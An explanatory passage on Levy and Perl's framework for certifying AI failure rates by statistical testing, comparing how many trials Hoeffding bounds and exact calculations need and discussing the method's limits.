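Developers can use Kaur's calculation to find how many trials they need once somebody has chosen a limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority choose the limit. In their first stage, the authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The second stage is again an upper-limit test: the developer tests the system on random variations within that range, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at or below the limit. They write that no major jurisdiction has set such failure rates for high-risk AI, and that engineers cannot derive them, because the authority has to decide how much harm society will accept.

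Levy and Perl take their upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true failure rate is. For n independent trials and a 5% error rate, the bound is the observed failure rate plus √(ln 20 / 2n), so it is well above zero in a small test even if no trial fails. They acknowledge that such bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

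| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed, exact calculation | Clean trials needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million |

Hoeffding's formula needs so many more trials because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% failure rate would produce, while rare failures vary much less. The difference would be smaller in a time-horizon test, where the success rates that matter are close to 50%. If a system solved 30% of its four-hour tasks, a developer would need about 23 independent tasks to show by exact calculation that its true success rate was below 50%, and roughly 40 with Hoeffding's formula.

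Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with an automatic braking system for cars and borrow a limit from aviation, one failure per billion hours. For a failure rate of one in a billion and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's formula requires more than two billion billion trials, and the exact calculation still requires 4.6 billion. They describe the example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real braking system.

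The method estimates the failure rate for each input from the system's confidence scores, assuming that these follow a bell-shaped curve. Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often break this assumption when the inputs contain random typing errors. In two checks the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures, but without the assumption the method gives no formal guarantee. It also covers only random faults, so a certificate would not limit how often a model helps somebody who is deliberately trying to misuse it.
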